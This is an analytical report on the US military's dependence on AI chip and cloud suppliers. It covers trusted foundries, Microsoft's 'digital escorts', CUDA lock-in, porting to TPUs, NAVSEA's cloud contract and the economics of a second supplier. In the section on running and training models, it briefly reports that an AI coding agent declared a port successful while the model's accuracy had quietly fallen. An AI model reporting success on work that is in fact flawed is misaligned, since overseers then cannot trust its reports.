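The Pentagon's older solution was to control who makes the chip. In 2004 it began the Trusted Foundry programme with IBM, which made chips for secret systems in its American factories. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, later began accrediting other companies for design, manufacture, packaging and testing. An accredited supplier keeps records that show officials who handled the chip at each step, and protects the work from tampering and theft. This makes an attack harder, but accreditation does not guarantee that every employee is honest.

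The Pentagon's rules require an accredited supplier mainly for chips designed or adapted for a particular military use. A radar maker that orders a custom processor has to use an accredited supplier, but a cloud company that buys standard Nvidia accelerators generally doesn't, even if it puts them in a data centre for secret work.

Extending the rule to accelerators would leave the Pentagon with almost nothing to buy. In 2015 IBM gave up its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, then owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018. The armed forces account for only a percent or two of chip demand, too little to keep a leading-edge factory busy or to persuade TSMC to run its factories in Taiwan under American security rules.

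The government has put money into Intel as a possible answer. In 2024 it awarded the company up to $3 billion for a "Secure Enclave" to make advanced chips for defence, and in 2025 it took a stake of about 10%. This could give the Pentagon a trusted source of custom processors, but to get trusted accelerators it would also need Nvidia or another designer to rework a product for Intel's factories. For now the Pentagon has to rely on commercial chips and whatever testing it can do.

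### Microsoft's engineers in China

Someone who wants to get into a military system may not need to tamper with its chips if support staff already have access. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. Because the rules required people with access to be American citizens or permanent residents, Microsoft employed US citizens with security clearances, called "digital escorts", as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

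An engineer in China would describe a job, such as fixing a fault or updating a firewall, and supply the commands for the escort to enter into the government's system. Many escorts knew far less about computing than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Microsoft replied that the engineers had no direct access and that it had other safeguards, including internal review of requests. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had abused the arrangement.

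The Pentagon's leaders didn't know about the arrangement, so they could hardly oversee it. John Sherman, the Pentagon's former chief information officer, said he probably should have known. Microsoft had told the government about escorted access, but ProPublica later found that a security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention China.

Three days after the first article, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. In August Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit. Microsoft remained one of the Pentagon's main cloud providers and joined the agreements for classified networks the next year. The government therefore quickly changed the conduct of a supplier it was not going to drop, but only after the practice had gone on for nearly a decade and a journalist had reported it.

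### Whether large companies are easier to watch

Both cases give some support to people who prefer large public companies as military suppliers. Nvidia and Microsoft publish audited accounts, face shareholder lawsuits if they mislead investors, and have reporters who cover little else. Huang testified under oath to senators on live television within three weeks of resigning. Megaspeed is a private company whose former chief executive gave Singapore's police a misleading account of her role, and Reuters could not reach her for comment. A small contractor could run a similar escort system for years without journalists noticing.

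This is a fair argument for choosing Nvidia over an obscure reseller. It is a weaker argument for relying on public scrutiny in place of government oversight, because most of the people who watch a public company care about its profits. When Huang returned, investors drove Nvidia's shares up by a third even though the investigations were unfinished. Microsoft's use of cheaper engineers abroad was too minor for its annual report, but it mattered a good deal to the Pentagon. A military that wants to know where a supplier's support staff work, or what the supplier does to check on resold chips, has to secure a right to that information in the contract and employ people who will use it.

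## How hard it is to change hardware supplier

Nvidia is hard to discipline mainly because its customers can't easily switch suppliers, and the obstacle is mostly software. A military that moves an AI system from Nvidia's accelerators to Google's or AMD's can keep the same model, but it has to replace much of the code between the model and the chip, test the result and get it approved again. Recorded and estimated times range from under two hours for a small research project to at least three years for a Navy cloud.

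### What ties software to a chip

Most developers write AI models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. A PyTorch program lists operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, with little detail about how a chip should carry them out. For each operation, PyTorch calls a *kernel*, a small program written for one kind of chip. The kernel divides the work among the chip's processing units and moves numbers in and out of memory.

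Most kernels for Nvidia's chips use CUDA, a programming layer that Nvidia released in 2007 and that officially works only on its own products. Nvidia also supplies libraries of ready-made kernels, such as cuBLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic whose source code it keeps secret. A developer who switches to another supplier's chips can keep most of the PyTorch program but needs a different set of kernels.

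Fast kernels are specific to a model as well as to a chip. *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Nvidia's older Hopper chips need specially tuned kernels to run the new model Kimi K3 well, and that nobody has written them. An army with older Nvidia chips could therefore lack the kernels it needs to run a new model well, even if it stays with the same supplier.

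Large models run on many chips at once, so engineers also have to tune the traffic between them. Nvidia's NVL72 cabinet links 72 accelerators, while Google's network can link more than a thousand TPUs, and the best way to divide up a model differs between the two. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes how engineers prepared the open model Qwen3.5 for Google's chips. One software change merged two messages that the chips exchange at each layer of a model. In tests on another model, DeepSeek-V3, this saved 80 microseconds per layer, or about 4.6 milliseconds each time data passed through the model. The preparation took hundreds of engineering hours. Few people can do this work, and a military needs people who also have security clearances.

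Security approval adds to the delay. Officials approve a particular combination of hardware, software and settings, so a new chip can require another review even if users notice no difference.

### Running a model and training one

A finished model is easier to move to another supplier's chips than a training project is. Any accelerators with enough memory can hold its weights, and free serving programs such as vLLM support chips from several manufacturers. Engineers can check the move by giving both machines the same questions and comparing the outputs. These won't match exactly, because chips round numbers differently, but large errors are usually noticeable.

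Small differences can build up over thousands of training steps. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) gives an example in which an AI coding agent moved a small project from one Nvidia GPU to four TPUs. The program finished without an error and the agent reported success, but the model's accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%.

The likely cause was a step called *gradient clipping*. After each batch of 32 examples, the program calculates a correction to the model's weights. If the correction exceeds a limit, the program shrinks it, so that one odd batch can't change the weights too much. The GPU applied the limit once, to the combined correction from all 32 examples. On the TPUs, each chip applied it to the correction from its own eight examples before the chips averaged their results.

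The size of the correction depends on whether the program averages first or applies the limit first. Suppose the limit is 1 and the four chips calculate corrections of 4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, all in the same direction. If the program averages first, it gets 1.375 and shrinks that to 1. If each chip applies the limit first, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or 0.625, and the model learns more slowly, even though the user's settings are the same. On a single TPU, where this problem couldn't arise, the migrated project reached 86.54%.

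Zhipu showed with GLM-5 that a developer can do without Nvidia even to train a model. Changing supplier is easier for armed forces that mostly run finished models.

### The same models on different chips

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures how fast different accelerators run the same open models and what the output costs. The cost depends heavily on how quickly each user wants an answer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) compares a bus, which is cheap per passenger but makes everyone wait, with a race car. In one test, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. (A token is roughly three-quarters of a word.)

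In the table, the Qwen3.5 figures come from Ibarra and colleagues, the GLM 5.1 figures from SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro figures from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*. Prices can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the models and tasks differ.

| Model and task | Nvidia, cost per million tokens | Competitor, cost per million tokens |
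|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, at 100 tokens a second for each user | B200 $0.222, B300 $0.276 | Google TPUv7 $0.181 |
| GLM 5.1, long questions with short answers | GB200 rack $0.049 | AMD MI355X $0.342 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, long tasks by AI agents | B200 about $0.008 | AMD MI355X $0.018 |

Google's TPUv7 chip was slower than Nvidia's at most speeds, but its output was cheaper because the chip costs much less per hour. The result slightly overstates Google's advantage, because Qwen3.5 was the first model its engineers prepared for the new software. Nvidia also keeps its lead when a model uses 4-bit numbers, which save memory and time at some loss of quality and which the TPUv7 can't process directly. The TPU was about 30% worse value at middling speeds than Nvidia's GB300 racks, which use separate groups of chips for the two stages of answering a question. Ibarra and colleagues expect that gap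 to close within months.

AMD's results depend heavily on software. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found Nvidia up to five times cheaper at one speed when both companies' chips ran the same open-source program, but calls this "a snapshot, not a verdict". A companion article found that the same AMD chip beat Nvidia's GB300 rack over part of the range when it ran AMD's own program. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that AMD fell behind when serving many users because it still had kernels to tune, even though its chip has 1.5 times the B200's memory. AMD complains in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* that Nvidia picks favourable settings. Using 8-bit numbers and without predicting several tokens at once, AMD finds its own chip cheaper than the GB300 at some speeds. Both vendors choose settings that suit them, so a ministry should test its own model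 at the speed its staff need. It should also expect to pay more than the prices in the table, which assume a buyer as large as a hyperscaler.

Comparable figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to find. In October 2025 SemiAnalysis planned to add the chips to the benchmark within two months, but in February 2026 *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) still listed the newest Trainium as a future addition.

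The largest developers have decided that using several kinds of chip is worth the effort. Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 of them bought outright, and also uses Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. OpenAI buys from Nvidia and AMD and has a chip of its own. Meta has long bought from Nvidia and, according to SemiAnalysis, is also a large TPU customer. AMD offers OpenAI rebates in AMD shares. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) puts these rebates at up to 105%. A big enough customer may therefore in effect be paid to switch, but a defence ministry should not expect such terms.

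If a ministry rents a model that already runs on two makers' chips, the developer has done most of the porting, but the ministry still needs a security-cleared site with each kind of chip. The Pentagon gave up one of the developers best placed to offer such a model when it excluded Anthropic.

### What coding agents have changed

AI agents have made it very cheap to move small projects to different hardware. Sun and colleagues chose ten of the 148 PyTorch research projects they had collected and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move them from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs. The agent's median cost was $9.74 per project, and the median time was 1.88 hours, excluding time spent waiting for people. Eight of the ten projects still did what the original code did. A person had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project.

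The agent failed in 53 of its 70 attempts. In 26 of those failures, the program gave no error message. Usually the program was very slow because it kept recompiling, but in a few cases an unchanged library had altered the calculation. Once ported, the projects cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much for a full run on the TPU as on the GPU, and only three of the ten became both faster and cheaper.

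All ten projects could run on a single chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, so they are weak evidence about a system spread over thousands of accelerators. Writing kernels is a better test of the difficult part. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write kernels for 110 common operations on six makes of chip. Claude Code, running a model from early 2026, got between 83% and 96% of them right, depending on the chip. Writing for the five alternatives to Nvidia took 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens and 1.67 to 2 times as long as writing for Nvidia. The longest run took 18 hours, which is still very little compared with a year of an engineer's time. But on that chip the new kernels ran at 18% of the speed of the existing ones, compared with 86% on Nvidia's. The agent also got only 68% right on a set of specialised kernels from vLLM, the kind that language models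 need, even when writing for Nvidia.

In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), GPT-5 translated only 24% of PyTorch operations correctly into code for AMD's chips, and a much smaller model trained on AMD code got 34% right. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so today's best models would surely do better.

Chip makers are also removing some of the work of switching. In October 2026 Google and Meta published TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. For one of the projects, the agent then only had to add three short files and change none of the originals. Training on the TPU ran 1.86 times as fast as on an Nvidia L4 and cost 25% less, although the L4 is a small GPU and far from the frontier.

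Agents can therefore produce a first working version with little effort, but people still have to check that it does the same job as the original. Only seven of the 148 projects came with tests written by their authors, so a military that keeps good tests would find this easier than most researchers do. On a classified system, though, the agent has to run inside the closed network, and everyone who checks its work needs clearance.

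### The Navy's cloud

The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the US Navy's ships, found in 2025 that it couldn't leave Microsoft, though chips weren't at issue. Its cloud served 15 Navy programmes and was used for jobs such as testing weapons and tracking which ships were ready to sail. NAVSEA had built it entirely from the tools of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including those for running databases, storing encryption keys, monitoring the system and passing data between its unclassified and secret parts.

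In April 2025 NAVSEA asked all four suppliers on the Pentagon's main cloud contract whether they could do the work. Amazon, Google and Oracle said they couldn't support the whole system in its existing form or in the time available. According to NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*, the government would have to "re-engineer the solution from the ground up" and have its security approved again before another company could host it.

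Officials blacked out the cost of leaving Microsoft in the published document. They also blacked out the contract's value, according to Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025). Both figures appeared five months later in a Government Accountability Office (GAO) ruling on a complaint from the displaced contractor. According to GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), NAVSEA estimated that leaving would cost $80 million and take at least 36 months, about five times as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude. The order NAVSEA gave Microsoft was worth about $64.6 million over up to three years. By that estimate, leaving would have cost about 24% more than staying for the whole contract, and NAVSEA would also have had to pay for the old system during the rebuild.

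NAVSEA produced the estimate to justify buying without competition, so it had a reason to choose a high one. The auditors were ruling on a different question. The technical explanation is more persuasive because it identifies the services the system depended on, none of which is an accelerator. A military could port its model to AMD's chips in a week and still be unable to move the databases and security tools around it.

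Other services have similar trouble. The Pentagon cancelled the Air Force's $1.4 billion Cloud One contract in favour of the main cloud contract, which uses the same four companies. A manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that users may still have to rebuild some systems if they change provider (*DOD Canceled the Air Force's $1.4B 'Cloud One' Contract*). The Department of the Navy now has orders with all four companies, which gives it a choice for new systems but doesn't make the old ones portable.

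### Contract terms that make leaving cheaper

NAVSEA plans to put future software in open *containers*, packages that hold an application and the supporting programs it needs, so that the software can run in any company's cloud. Requiring this at the start is much cheaper than adding it later. Some contract terms also make it easier to change supplier.

*Data rights* should let the customer take away everything a new supplier would need: the data in a usable format, the labels, the settings, the technical documents and the weights of any model the old supplier has adapted with the customer's data. Hegseth's modular-architecture rule already requires *documented interfaces*.

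An *exit test* is a rehearsal for leaving. For an AI system, it could work like this:

1. Save a set of typical tasks, with the current system's answers and speed.
2. Move a copy to the second supplier's machines, using as many chips as it would need in service.
3. Compare the results with limits agreed beforehand, and have a person examine any difference.
4. Record how many days and how much money the move took, and repeat the test after major updates.

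In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a clipping error appeared only on four chips, so a test on one chip would have missed it. A numerical check also stopped the agent seven times, and six of those were false alarms, so automatic limits aren't enough. The contract should oblige the current supplier to help with the test, since the supplier has a strong incentive to make the move look difficult.

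Congress has taken a small step in this direction. Section 6602(d) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, requires the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to write model contract terms. The terms must address rights to technical data, "minimize dependency on proprietary information" and encourage competition, including through a preference for interoperable products (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602*, 2025). But agency heads only have to consider the terms, and the subsection sets no deadline. Because it covers intelligence agencies, it wouldn't have applied to a shipbuilding command like NAVSEA.

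The law firm WilmerHale, in its guide *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), expects the terms to influence contracts anyway. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, doubts that agencies will insist on them in negotiations, though he thinks stronger rights would make it easier to drop a supplier that performs badly. A House bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *To provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*, would go further for the Pentagon, requiring technology that works across several clouds unless this was infeasible or a security risk.

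Portability has drawbacks. NAVSEA chose Microsoft's own tools partly because they were fast and came with security approval, and a kernel that works on every chip is usually slower than one tuned for a single chip. Accepting these drawbacks makes sense for tasks that a military couldn't suspend for a few months, but probably not for the rest.

### When a second supplier pays for itself

Suppose a military estimates a 5% chance each year of losing its main hardware supplier, and expects the interruption to cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year (0.05 × $10 billion). A second supplier that costs $300 million a year is then worth having only if it reduces that loss by at least 60% (300 ÷ 500).

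How much a second supplier reduces the damage from an interruption depends on how fast the military can switch and on whether the same event would stop both suppliers. The table assumes an interruption lasts a year and does equal damage each month.

| Time to switch | Share of the risk common to both suppliers | Loss removed | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | $500 million |
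| 3 months | None | 75% | $375 million |
| 7 months, as with Claude | None | 42% | $208 million |
| 3 months | 20% | 60% | $300 million |
| 3 months | 60% | 30% | $150 million |
| 36 months, as NAVSEA estimated | None | 0% | Nothing |

Nvidia, Google and AMD all rely on TSMC to make their chips, so the risk they share comes mostly from TSMC. If trouble there accounts for 60% of the risk, even an instant switch between suppliers avoids only 40% of the expected loss, or $200 million. A second supplier then costs more than it saves, however good its software is. A contract with a chip designer that used Samsung's or Intel's factories would protect against more of the risk, but the military would have fewer products to choose from.

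The purchase may still make sense for other reasons. If competition between the two suppliers cut the military's bills by $100 million a year, the net cost would fall to $200 million, and the second supplier would have to remove only 40% of the loss. A government may also be willing to pay more than the expected loss, as people do when they insure a house, because an interruption during a war could do harm that money can't repair. The 5% probability is also uncertain. If it were 10%, the second supplier would have to remove only 30% of the loss, even without the savings from competition.

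Spare chips are a better buy than a second supplier for protection against trouble at the foundry. Enough spares to keep a hypothetical Pentagon fleet of 100,000 accelerators running through a three-year blockade would cost about $200 million a year. They need no new software and would work on the day TSMC stopped deliveries. They wouldn't help if a cloud company closed the military's account, which is where a second supplier is most useful.
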